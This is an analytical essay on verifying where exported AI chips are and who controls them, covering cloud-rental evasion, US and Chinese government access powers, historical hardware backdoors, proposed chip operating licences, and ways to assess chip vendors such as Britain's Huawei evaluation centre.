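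The records are weak evidence because the cloud company writes them and may be the one cheating. It could rent chips to a Chinese company and bill the hours to a front company in Singapore, and its accounts would still balance. An auditor could trace the payments, or compare the bills with signed counters on the chips if those become reliable. If the cloud company billed for 8,000 chips while the counters showed 10,000 in use, it would have to explain the difference. Companies that own their chips have no cloud bills to audit, so auditors would need other ways to check them.

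A customer can also divide its work among several cloud companies. According to research that Ansari cites, BLOOM's training, which took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could have been disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. The machines in a more recent training run, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, so there would be little traffic between sites to reveal such a scheme.

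The November rule covers part of this problem by adding together "linked data centers", which are separate sites that operate as a single pool. But suppose a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated cloud companies. Each rental would be under the limit of about 750, but the Chinese company would have 14,000 chips in total. If it used them all for one training run, the sites might well count as linked, but none of the cloud companies could tell from its own records.

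Avellar and Grunewald therefore want cloud companies to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Competitors will be reluctant to show each other their customer lists, but they could send BIS just the name of each large customer and the number of chips it rents. BIS could then find the 14,000 chips, as long as the customer used the same name with every company.

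## Adding the home government's access to the threat model

The customer lists that could help BIS find 14,000 scattered chips would also be useful to an intelligence agency, as would Nvidia's records of which building each GPU responds from. A buyer in Malaysia has to consider who else could obtain those records and who could alter the chips that produce them.

The vendor's home government needs its own entry in the threat model because the buyer can infer little about the government from evidence that the vendor is honest. Nvidia has a strong commercial reason not to plant a backdoor, since it could lose customers all over the world if even one were discovered. But officials could still open a crate at an airport without telling Nvidia. Equally, a government may want something that its own law doesn't let it demand, and a vendor may fight a demand in court.

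### Seven routes to a chip

| Route | What it could allow | Can it single out one customer? | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for stored data | Reading past attestation, location and usage records, but not changing them | Yes, by name | An order in the vendor's files, which the customer may never see |
| Compelled technical help in secret | A live copy of the reports, or help in collecting more | Yes | Sealed papers, and a few employees who know |
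| Early knowledge of unpatched flaws | Breaking into chips, and perhaps copying keys or forging attestations | Yes, although every chip of the type has the flaw | Little, unless someone catches the attack |
| Signing altered firmware | False reports of any kind, theft of data, or a shutdown | Yes | A signed file that the customer could keep and study |
| Interception in shipping | A separate tracker, or spying through the server around the chip | Yes, by parcel | A device that someone could find |
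| Secret ownership | Anything the vendor could do, including certifying false keys | Yes, by selling customers different versions | Contracts, payments and insiders |
| Pressure through licences | Informal help with any of the above, or an end to updates and certificates | Yes, by refusing one buyer's licence | The buyer sees a refusal, but not a private request to the vendor |

BIS is part of Nvidia's home government, so it can disregard most of this table when it relies on Nvidia. The Malaysian buyer should consider every row. A Chinese treaty official would care most about the routes that can make a report false, since the treaty check is meant to reveal where American chips are.

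Altered firmware is probably the worst of these for the buyer, and it can be hard to detect. If Nvidia sent the buyer a file that no other customer received, the buyer could discover this by comparing the file's fingerprint with other customers' fingerprints. But firmware can read the identity of the chip it runs on, so Nvidia could send every customer the same file, containing a function that activates only on the buyer's 1,000 chips. All the fingerprints would then match.

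### What the law permits

American and Chinese law both give the government ways to obtain a vendor's help. They differ mainly in who reviews a demand and how the government learns of software flaws.

| Power | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining stored data | CLOUD Act (2018): a service provider must disclose data it controls, in any country | National Intelligence Law (2017): agencies may ask any organisation for necessary help |
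| Secret technical help | Directives under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act; surveillance orders against individual targets | The same law, with a duty to keep the secret |
| Review | Courts, some of them secret, which can set a demand aside | A right to report abuses, but no procedure for a court to approve a request |
| Unpatched flaws | No general duty on vendors to report them to the state | Suppliers must report them to a ministry within two days |
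| Export licences | BIS can attach conditions, and can suspend or revoke a licence without notice | Licensing under the Export Control Law (2020) |

The CLOUD Act removes most of the protection a buyer might expect from storing data outside the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), the Act covers data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. Providers include any company that offers the public computer storage or processing over a network, which plausibly describes Fleet Intelligence's cloud service. If so, the Act would still cover the service's records after a move to Kuala Lumpur, as long as Nvidia controlled them.

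The department stresses that investigators need a warrant from an independent judge, who must find probable cause that a specific crime has occurred. That protection applies to the contents of communications. For many other customer records, American law requires only a court order with a lower standard, or even just a subpoena, and a GPU's location history could fall under either rule. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, a critical essay on chip tracking, expects that the government could easily subpoena exporters' location data.

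A foreign law may forbid a disclosure that an American order requires. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act* explains that the Act tries to resolve such conflicts through comity, or respect for another country's sovereignty. The Justice Department points out that France, Brazil, Australia and many other countries claim the same power to order disclosure from companies within their jurisdiction. A buyer who switched to a French provider would mainly change which government could order the disclosure.

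Section 702 is closer to what a suspicious buyer fears. It let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Under the text published on govinfo, the US government's documents site, officials could direct a provider to supply "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection while keeping the collection secret. The government paid the provider for its help, and the provider was immune from lawsuits over it.

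Section 702 of FISA lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives remain in force until they expire, and that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can still punish a provider that refuses to comply. In 2008 the court enforced a directive issued under an earlier surveillance law after that law had expired.

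According to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, existing court orders let collection under FISA Section 702 continue until 17 March 2027. Intelligence chiefs asked Congress in November to restore the section. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), Congress had not decided by 18 November whether to do so through the annual defence bill, which is also the route for the Chip Security Act.

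If Congress does nothing, after March agencies will generally need a separate order for each target and probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would protect a private cloud company in Malaysia more than it would protect a Chinese state laboratory. These orders can still require a named company to give technical help.

Nobody outside the government can be sure whether Section 702 applies to a chip vendor. The definition in CustomsMobile's *§ 1881. Definitions*, a copy of the US Code, covers any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. Congress exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants, but not chip companies. Nvidia's cloud service seems to fit the definition better than its hardware sales do.

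A directive is also limited to helping the government collect information, with minimal interference to the provider's service. An order to shut down a customer's chips, or to certify a false location to a treaty partner, doesn't seem to help with collection, so a government that wanted either would need some other legal power or a vendor willing to act without one.

Because the directives are secret, buyers can't take the absence of known directives as evidence that none exist. Providers must file their challenges under seal, and the government must keep each directive for at least ten years, but only in its own files. Even the court's general rulings can be published late. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the March 2026 ruling that renewed the collection was due for release by 13 September and still unpublished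 44 days later.

The law on ordering a vendor to sign altered software is less settled. In February 2016 an American magistrate judge ordered Apple to write and sign special software so that the FBI could guess the passcode of a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple publicly refused. The FBI found another way in and the government dropped the case the next month, so no higher court ruled on whether the government was entitled to the order.

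Export licences give the government influence without any of these procedures, because Nvidia needs a licence for many of its foreign sales. Some licence conditions also put the chips within physical reach of the government or its contractors. In January 2026, BIS made independent testing in the United States a condition of selling H200s to China. The stated purpose was to confirm the chips' performance, but a wary Chinese buyer will notice that the chips pass through an American laboratory before delivery.

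The government has also bargained with licences. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. The deal is good evidence that officials will ask for unusual things in exchange for a licence, but it doesn't show that they have ever asked for a backdoor.

Chinese law is broader and sets out much less procedure. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. A reluctant vendor could use the "in accordance with law" qualifier to argue that a request is unlawful, and Article 27 lets anyone report an agency that exceeds its powers, but the law doesn't establish an independent court to hear challenges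 to requests.

The law shows what an agency could ask for and how hard it would be to refuse, but it isn't evidence that every Chinese company is helping to spy. The difference in review still matters to a buyer who hopes that a vendor would resist, because Apple could refuse an order, publish its reasons and wait for a judge to rule, and a Chinese company would find that very difficult.

China's rules on security flaws, which took effect on 1 September 2021, are more specific. A supplier of hardware or software that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules also restrict publishing details of a flaw before a fix exists, and sharing undisclosed flaws with foreigners other than the product's supplier. Firmware fixes often take weeks, so the state will usually know about a flaw while customers are still exposed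 to it.

A government that learns of a flaw doesn't necessarily use it in an attack. In 2022 Microsoft said that a rise in attacks by China-based state groups using unpatched flaws probably reflected the first year of the new rules. Microsoft has a good view of the attacks, so its judgement is informed, but it doesn't trace a particular report to a particular attack.

The United States has no equivalent duty, but its agencies look for flaws themselves and keep some of them secret, under a review process whose rules the White House published in 2017. Vendors can also tell agencies about flaws voluntarily. Bloomberg reported in 2013 that Microsoft gave US agencies information about bugs before releasing fixes. The buyer should therefore fill in this row for both countries, noting that the US entry rests on discretion rather than a legal duty.

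### Four earlier cases

**Crypto AG**, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, citing internal intelligence histories, that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had the machines weakened so they could read customers' messages. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

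Secret ownership of a security vendor can evidently last 48 years, and most of the company's staff didn't know. Some friendly governments received secure machines while others received weakened ones, so the owners could choose their victims. The company was based in Switzerland, so a buyer who had examined only the home government's laws would have missed the problem.

None of this suggests that an agency secretly owns Nvidia. Control of a large listed company would be harder to hide, and outside researchers can buy Nvidia's chips and study them. Agencies also have less need for ownership if they can get what they want through an order or a stolen key.

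**Dual_EC and Juniper.** Chips make keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can reconstruct the keys. Dual_EC was a random-number generator that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2006. It used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. In simplified form, if the generator's secret state is *s*:

- the output is *s* × *Q*;
- the next secret state is *s* × *P*.

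Suppose whoever chose the points knew a number *d* such that *P* = *d* × *Q*. Multiplying the output by *d* gives *d* × *s* × *Q*, which equals *s* × *P*, the next secret state. That person can then predict all the later numbers, while everyone else would find *d* practically impossible to calculate. (The real generator withheld 16 bits of each output, so an eavesdropper would have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which is easy for a computer.)

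Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out in 2007 that such a *d* could exist. In 2013 the New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the National Security Agency (NSA) had written a backdoor into the standard. The claim that the NSA held *d* depends on those documents, because the mathematics proves only that the backdoor was possible.

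The American firewall maker Juniper Networks had adopted Dual_EC with its own *Q*. In 2012 intruders replaced the *Q* in Juniper's code with a different one. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code. For about three years, whoever knew the matching *d* could probably decrypt private traffic through the affected firewalls. Bloomberg later linked the intrusion to a Chinese state-backed group.

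A foreign agency may therefore have exploited an American agency's weakness just by changing a number. The same trick would work against a chip that generated its own device key with a rigged random number generator. The circuit would match its design and the firmware would match its fingerprint, but an outsider could predict the key. Generating the key inside the chip otherwise removes much of the need to trust the factory, but it wouldn't prevent this attack.

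In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an NSA document from June 2010 that described how staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers, installed hidden "beacon" implants and sent the packages on. A photograph showed people opening a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company later offered to ship equipment for some sensitive customers to addresses that wouldn't reveal the buyer.

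This is direct evidence that a government used the shipping route against chosen customers, apparently without the vendor's cooperation. It doesn't show that anyone altered a chip's internal circuits. An implant in a server could spy on data outside the GPU's protected area, but the GPU's attestation would still be accurate, because the GPU itself wouldn't have changed and the attestation doesn't cover a device soldered to the board beside it.

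In 1993, the Clinton administration announced an encryption chip called Clipper. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it so that police with legal authority could combine the halves and decrypt a suspect's calls. The government disclosed this access, though it classified the encryption method.

The public disclosure didn't make people trust the Clipper chip. Privacy groups and security experts objected, few people bought the phones, and the government gave up within a few years. The design also had a flaw. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that a user could forge the data field that identified the chip to police, because the check on that field was only 16 bits long. A criminal could therefore use the strong encryption while blocking the government's access.

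Clipper is the closest of the four to a mandated chip mechanism, although the administration never made it compulsory. It shows that telling buyers a mechanism exists may not be enough to win them over. But its failure is weaker evidence about location checks than about operating licences, because Clipper gave officials the keys to private conversations and a timing reply contains no such keys.

### The H20 dispute and the hidden trackers

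These cases were all public by the summer of 2025, when similar suspicion fell on AI chips. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with US limits on sales to China. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it expected to resume those sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks.

In its announcement, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed that US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The announcement included no test result, code or description of a backdoor in the H20. An account linked to Chinese state television repeated the allegation in August, again without a demonstration.

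Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. In a blog post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches and backdoors would help hackers, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The post made a decent argument against adding such features in future, but readers had only the company's word that the H20 had no backdoors, because Nvidia did not publish the firmware's source code or an independent audit with the post.

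Nvidia can't disprove the allegation by testing a chip, because the chip's next signed update could add a backdoor. The regulator could have proved its case by making one H20 do something its owner hadn't allowed, and China has laboratories capable of trying. The lack of a demonstration is therefore some evidence against the allegation, but not much, because an intelligence service that found a backdoor might prefer to keep quiet and exploit it.

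The claim about location was closer to the truth than the claim about shutdowns. Kellerman describes a start-up that showed it could locate an H100 to within 500 kilometres by having the chip exchange signals with Google's data centres. Nvidia released its own location software in December 2025, which TRT World described as optional. Software that a customer knowingly installs isn't a backdoor, so the release doesn't contradict Nvidia's denial. But Nvidia made the service compulsory for foreign neoclouds a year later, so buyers may not be much reassured that it was optional at first.

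Nvidia's denial also did not cover what officials might do to the servers around its chips. Reuters reported on 13 August 2025, citing two unnamed people with direct knowledge, that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. The shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips, and the trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers.

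If the report is accurate, the US government has used the shipping route for export enforcement as well as espionage. The trackers support the general Chinese complaint that American hardware can arrive with undisclosed additions, but not the allegation about the H20, because a tracker hidden in a server isn't part of the chip and can't read or stop the chip's computations.

Trackers have an advantage for BIS over chip-based reports because they work while the chips are in a crate. But people can find them. Court papers cited by Reuters quoted an alleged smuggler telling someone to look carefully for trackers. An honest buyer who found one would have good reason to search every later delivery and to doubt American assurances that a location check is the only tracking in use.

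### From reporting to licensing to disabling

A chip that only reports can expose its owner's location or activity, but it keeps working if the owner falls out with the US government. A chip that needs an operating licence runs only with continuing permission, so whoever grants the licence can stop the chip by not renewing it.

Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Infobae's account of an interview with MIT Technology Review. It would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before going online. The Chip Security Act would make it possible to locate a smuggled chip but not to turn it off, and Foster's bill is meant to close that gap. He has announced only the idea, so nobody can yet assess who would issue the licences or how an owner could appeal.

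The embedded off-switch that Petrie proposed in 2025 shows how such a licence could work in hardware. Thousands of small security blocks sit throughout the chip, each controlling some essential operation. Every block follows the same cycle:

1. It starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner.
3. An authoriser signs a licence for that number and sends it back.
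4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. The allowance falls with each operation, and at zero the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. Instead, the chip stops working when it no longer receives authorisation. This helps against smugglers, but it also gives the authoriser great power over lawful owners.

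The Malaysian company's 1,000 chips are worth $30 million to $40 million at the prices assumed earlier. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to repair a broken connection. If the United States stopped renewing them during a trade dispute, all the chips would be idle within the week. A power cut would idle them sooner, because every allowance returns to zero at power-on and the chips would need new licences to run again.

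Longer licences would protect the company, but they would also let a smuggler run stolen chips for longer. A six-month licence would give an owner half a year to negotiate or go to court, and would let a smuggler use stolen chips for the same period, as long as the power stayed on.

Most of the design's risk lies in the keys that sign licences. A thief who copied a key could authorise chips without limit. If somebody destroyed all the copies, the chips would stop permanently, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, though each backup is another place to steal from. Petrie would also require several independent parties to cooperate before anyone could use the keys. Who those parties would be is the most important question about the scheme for a foreign buyer, but Petrie leaves it open, suggesting domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement as options.

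If the authoriser knows who is asking, it can easily cut off one customer by not replying to them. In Petrie's main design, though, the random numbers don't identify the chip, so a company that had lost its permission could try passing its requests through a cooperating customer that still had it. To prevent this, the authoriser would have to count each customer's requests or demand an attestation with them, which would make the licensing system another source of location and usage data.

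Petrie had earlier proposed an off-switch that needs no new hardware. It would be built in firmware, using security features that chips already have, and would be the quickest version to deploy. It would be less secure against a determined attacker with the chip in a laboratory. But a vendor that can update firmware may be able to use this approach to turn a reporting chip into a licensed one after the buyer has paid for it.

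### Whether a mandate adds much to the danger

Opponents argue that mandated mechanisms will drive buyers away from American chips. Kellerman calls tracking combined with remote disabling "an enormous transfer of power to one actor", meaning the United States. He compares it with the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. The jet depends on maintenance, software updates and intelligence data that flow through the United States, and Washington could cut those off even though the jet's rumoured kill switch does not exist.

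The comparison with the F-35 is good, but it supports both sides. Allies who fly the F-35 depended on the United States before anyone worried about a kill switch, and owners of Nvidia chips similarly depend on Nvidia for updates and certificates. A government that can make Nvidia sign harmful firmware can do harm without a location check.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from the campaign for the bill, argues that timing software would not be a backdoor because it would be open rather than hidden, under the owner's control, and unable to see or stop the chip's work. The software would use the same channels as Nvidia's existing attestation service. This is a fair description of a well-built timing check, which would add little to the access that Nvidia's signing key already provides.

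Some of the fact sheet's other reassurances are weaker. The fact sheet claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, when the Act merely doesn't require them. It also argues that government surveillance isn't a concern because the location data stays with companies unless they find a problem. But because the companies hold the data, the government can demand it from them under the CLOUD Act or with a BIS subpoena.

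Supporters disagree about where the data would go. In the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, Kit Conklin, an executive at a risk-compliance firm, expects BIS to monitor millions of data points from chips around the world each day. If Conklin is right, the government would have a map of where the chips are without requesting it. Either way, a compulsory scheme would produce a more complete map than Nvidia's present customers provide, which is probably the largest addition to the government's access.

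There is little evidence about lost trust. China's regulator cited the American proposals in July 2025, when Congress had passed none of them, so the debate alone gave Beijing a useful argument. But China was also trying to build up its own chip industry and might well have discouraged purchases anyway. Conklin reports that earlier ideas for kill switches and geofencing (making a chip stop outside an approved area) met strong industry resistance, partly because chip companies worried about foreign sales. That worry reflects how they expected buyers to react, which may differ from how buyers would have reacted.

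Buyers may also distrust a product and still buy it if they have no good alternative. Kellerman cites an estimate that Europe will make only 11.7% of the world's chips by 2030, against a target of 20%. Orders could stay steady for years while governments pay for substitutes, so sales figures from the first year of a mandate wouldn't show the damage.

I find the supporters more convincing on location checks, provided that owners can inspect the software and the records contain little beyond a chip's identity and approximate position, but the opponents are more convincing on operating licences. The Malaysian company could reasonably accept a timing check and still refuse a chip that needs the US government's permission every few days. The US government could already get most of the information the check exposes, but the licence would let it shut down the company's business without breaking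 into any systems.

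## Assessing any chip vendor by the same questions

The Malaysian company could also buy its chips from another vendor. A Chinese vendor would expose it to a different government, and a small European one might be easier to hack. To compare them fairly, the company has to ask them all the same questions and accept the same kinds of evidence from each. An American agency should do this with American vendors too, because a vendor it knows well can still lose a key or sign a bad update.

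Nine questions cover most of what a relying party would otherwise have to take on trust:

| Question | Evidence that counts | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the signing keys? | An outside audit of where the keys are, and proof that no single person can use them | A statement that the keys are secure |
| Who can push firmware, and can the owner refuse? | A trial in which the owner declines an update and the chip still works and passes its checks | A contract that calls updates optional |
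| What may outsiders inspect? | Source code and design files, samples the inspector picks, and a right to publish | A certificate without the report behind it |
| Does the inspected code match the shipped code? | Inspectors build the firmware themselves and get the same file | A code review on the vendor's own computer |
| Which laws bind the firm? | The laws of every country where it keeps keys or key staff, and its record of contesting orders | The address of its headquarters; a promise to refuse |
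| What does it earn from a false or lax report? | Sales by destination, profit margins, penalties it has paid | A code of conduct |
| How does it guard against insiders? | A test in which a hired "insider" tries to get bad code signed | Background checks alone |
| How has it handled past flaws? | For each serious flaw, the dates of discovery, repair and installation | A low count of published flaws |
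| How fast could it be replaced? | The buyer's own work running on another vendor's chips | A list of competitors |

Vendors will answer many of these questions with assurances. Some will be true, but relying on an untested assurance is still a trust assumption, so it helps to mark each answer as demonstrated, claimed or unknown. Averaging the marks into a score would hide serious weaknesses. For example, if a vendor alone can sign and install firmware, even excellent background checks on its staff won't stop its government from ordering an update.

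The right to refuse an update gives an owner little protection if the vendor's verifier soon stops accepting the old firmware. If it stops after 30 days, for example, an owner who declined the update would then fail attestation, and under an export-control mandate would look like a smuggler. Owners need most updates, because the updates fix security holes, so a delay long enough for a third party to examine each one may be more useful than a right to refuse them.

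Security certificates are also weaker evidence than they seem. Flashbots points out that Common Criteria, the standard laboratories use to evaluate almost all secure hardware, explicitly rewards designs that aren't public. Secrecy slows attackers down, but it also means a vendor can score well partly because outsiders can't check its work. A vendor that refuses to publish isn't necessarily acting in bad faith, because chip factories' confidentiality agreements can prevent a designer from releasing a chip's layout.

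A vendor's earnings from lax checking are easier to estimate. If 10,000 chips reach forbidden buyers at $30,000 to $40,000 each, and the vendor keeps 70% of the price as profit (an invented margin), it earns $210 million to $280 million. With a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $840 million to $1.12 billion to make lax checking unprofitable.

An assessor can also test a supply chain by posing as a buyer. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, invented a company and asked online suppliers of military-grade chips to quote for part numbers that didn't exist. *The Die is Cast* (Levine, 2020) reports that at least 40 offers came back from vendors in China, and that a handful of these vendors supplied bogus parts. A similar test could show whether a chip vendor's distributors would fill an order with obvious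 signs of diversion.

The laws a vendor is subject to can count for it with one relying party and against it with another. American jurisdiction over Nvidia, for example, counts in its favor with BIS and against it with the Malaysian buyer. The answers to most of the other questions count the same way for everyone, since no honest party benefits from a badly guarded key.

### The British centre that examined Huawei

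Britain spent a decade putting several of these questions to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and published the results. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* describes a facility in Banbury, Oxfordshire, that opened in November 2010. Huawei owned it, but its 39 staff generally needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the centre's programme of work. The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair.

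The centre had unusually good access. It received Huawei's source code and equipment, and could run tests on replicas of several British operators' networks at once. In 2019 it completed 42 evaluations of single products and four of operators' wider deployments. The NCSC wanted it to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. Huawei's later laboratories in Germany and Belgium were open only to network operators, not to intelligence agencies, according to Fortune (2019).

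Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters each year and found no major concerns in 2019. In 2020, however, Huawei was late with six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre requested, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). The board was satisfied that this hadn't affected the centre's work, but such delays would still worry a suspicious buyer.

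The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and weak cryptography. The NCSC attributed the increase to the centre's growing skill and to some badly written components, rather than to a further decline in the quality of Huawei's work. A count of known flaws is therefore a poor way to compare vendors unless the assessor also knows how hard people have looked for flaws in each vendor's products.

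Huawei's repairs could be as worrying as the flaws they fixed. In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in equipment for fixed-line networks. Huawei patched them on time but added a command that could switch off some of the product's other defences. The HCSEC Oversight Board said this showed "a complete lack of security awareness".

The centre also struggled to confirm that the source code it examined matched the software on the equipment. A build process turns source code into the binary file that the equipment runs, so reading the source is of little use to an inspector unless the two match. The centre first tried to confirm a match in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had sent it only a subset of the code. By 2018 it had succeeded for one product, but no British operator could install that version, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report. The centre had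 matched eight builds by the end of 2019, through special projects rather than as a routine result of Huawei's development process. Four British operators were also running five versions of Huawei's 5G base-station software between them, and the centre had to analyse each one.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) advised ministers' security adviser that the centre's work had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks. Two years later the board could offer "only limited assurance", as reported in Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*, and it repeated that judgement in 2019 and 2020. It could still give some assurance because the centre understood the defects in installed equipment fairly well, so the NCSC could direct repairs in an emergency. It withheld full assurance because Huawei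 had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving but hadn't shown that it could write and maintain software well enough for anyone to be confident about future products.

The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) went much further, claiming that the 2019 report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors. The NCSC had judged only the origin of the flaws the centre found. At that stage the centre could match hardly any of the shipped code to its source, so it could not rule out a backdoor in the rest.

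By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed most of the specific problems, but the board still saw no overall improvement in quality. US sanctions had meanwhile undermined the arrangement by pushing Huawei to redesign products without American parts. The NCSC doubted that it and the centre could provide enough assurance about some of the redesigned products. In July 2020 the British government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

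### What carries over to AI chips

Attestation could make one part of the British method more powerful. An inspection of an AI chip's firmware would ideally run as follows:

1. Inspectors read the source code and build the firmware from it themselves.
2. They compare the fingerprint of their file with the reference value that the vendor publishes.
3. Each chip's attestation shows that it started with that same file.

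Without the first two steps, an attestation shows only that the chip started with a file the vendor had approved. The second step is stricter than the British test, which accepted files that were equivalent rather than identical if somebody could explain the differences. An AI chip vendor would need a build process that produces exactly the same file every time, apart from the signature.

Chip hardware would be harder to examine than the products the British centre in Banbury reviewed. The centre worked mainly on software, and when Huawei began to replace American parts, the centre found that it would need to put more effort and skill into analysing hardware. Levine writes that there is no assured way to determine whether someone has tampered with a chip, and that replacing the device is the only cure for a malicious circuit.

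A single small buyer also couldn't afford such a centre. If 40 specialists and their laboratory cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), the Malaysian company would pay $10,000 a year for each of its 1,000 chips, which is at least a quarter of the purchase price. Spread over 100,000 chips, the cost would be $100 per chip per year. A group of governments could afford that, and their combined orders would give the vendor a reason to cooperate. The vendor might still need its own government's permission, because American export controls also cover some chip design data.

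The governments would also have to decide who hears about a flaw first. The British centre normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. For a Huawei product today, that would start the two-day reporting period under China's rules. In rare cases, including one in 2019, the centre withheld full details from Huawei while Britain protected itself. But the NCSC belongs to an intelligence agency, so the arrangement gave Britain early knowledge of flaws in equipment that other countries used. A buyer in a third country would have to add the host of any inspection centre to its list of adversaries.

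### How the EU, the United States and China judge suppliers

Governments already have official tests for technology suppliers, though they wrote most of them with telecoms equipment in mind.

| Instrument | Main test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU 5G toolbox (2020) | Likelihood of interference by a non-EU state, reliability of supply, product quality | Advice to member states |
| Revised EU Cybersecurity Act (proposed January 2026) | Risk of foreign influence over a supplier | Still a draft in early December 2026 |
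| US technology supply-chain rules (from 2019) | Ownership, control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary" | Binding |
| US federal purchasing bans (from 2018) | Named companies, such as Huawei | Binding on agencies and many contractors |
| China's Cybersecurity Review Measures (2022 version) | Risk of sabotage, data theft or a cut in supply | Binding on operators of critical infrastructure |
| China's guidance on state-funded data centres (2025) | Whether the AI chip is foreign | Reported from unnamed sources |

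The EU toolbox comes closest to the nine questions. It bases its assessment of the likelihood of interference on the supplier's links to its government, its ownership, the laws it has to obey and the checks on those laws. It also covers the supplier's security practices and control over its own supply chain.

The European Commission's January 2026 draft would have let the Commission designate an entire country as a cybersecurity concern. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026) lists some of the proposed factors, including whether companies must report flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them, and whether courts can correct abuses. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, also lists the country's history of cyberattacks.

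Applied evenly, these factors would raise concerns about more than one country. China does badly on the first two. The United States passes the first and probably the second, although some of its courts sit in secret. Its interception of Cisco's parcels would count against it on the third.

According to Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States' Concerns Over EU Competence*, suppliers controlled by a designated country would have lost access to EU funding and public contracts, and their customers might have had to remove equipment they had bought lawfully. The draft covers 18 critical sectors, according to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*. Existing EU law includes cloud companies and data centres in such sectors, so the Act could plausibly apply to AI chips.

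The EU's revised Cybersecurity Act might also restrict the reports that AI chips send about themselves. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) describes possible limits on transferring data outside the EU, including for remote processing. Such a limit could apply to a service that streams readings from a data centre in Frankfurt to a vendor in California.

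The member states abandoned the country designation in late November 2026, Kitson (2026) reports in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*. Regulators would assess individual companies instead. They would still consider "non-technical" risks from countries outside the EU, sector by sector, according to *ΕΕ* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. A supplier's home law would therefore still matter, but no government would have to accuse another by name.

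The change is weak evidence that nationality is a bad guide to risk, because the governments had other motives. According to the Russian report *Страны ЕС отказались от идеи объявлять целые государства киберугрозой* (2026), they feared Chinese trade retaliation. Some had also questioned whether the EU could make such decisions, since its members are responsible for national security. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who is working on the law, objected that refusing even to name risky states could reduce the EU's geopolitical influence. His objection is about diplomacy and doesn't show that the new version would let through a dangerous supplier.

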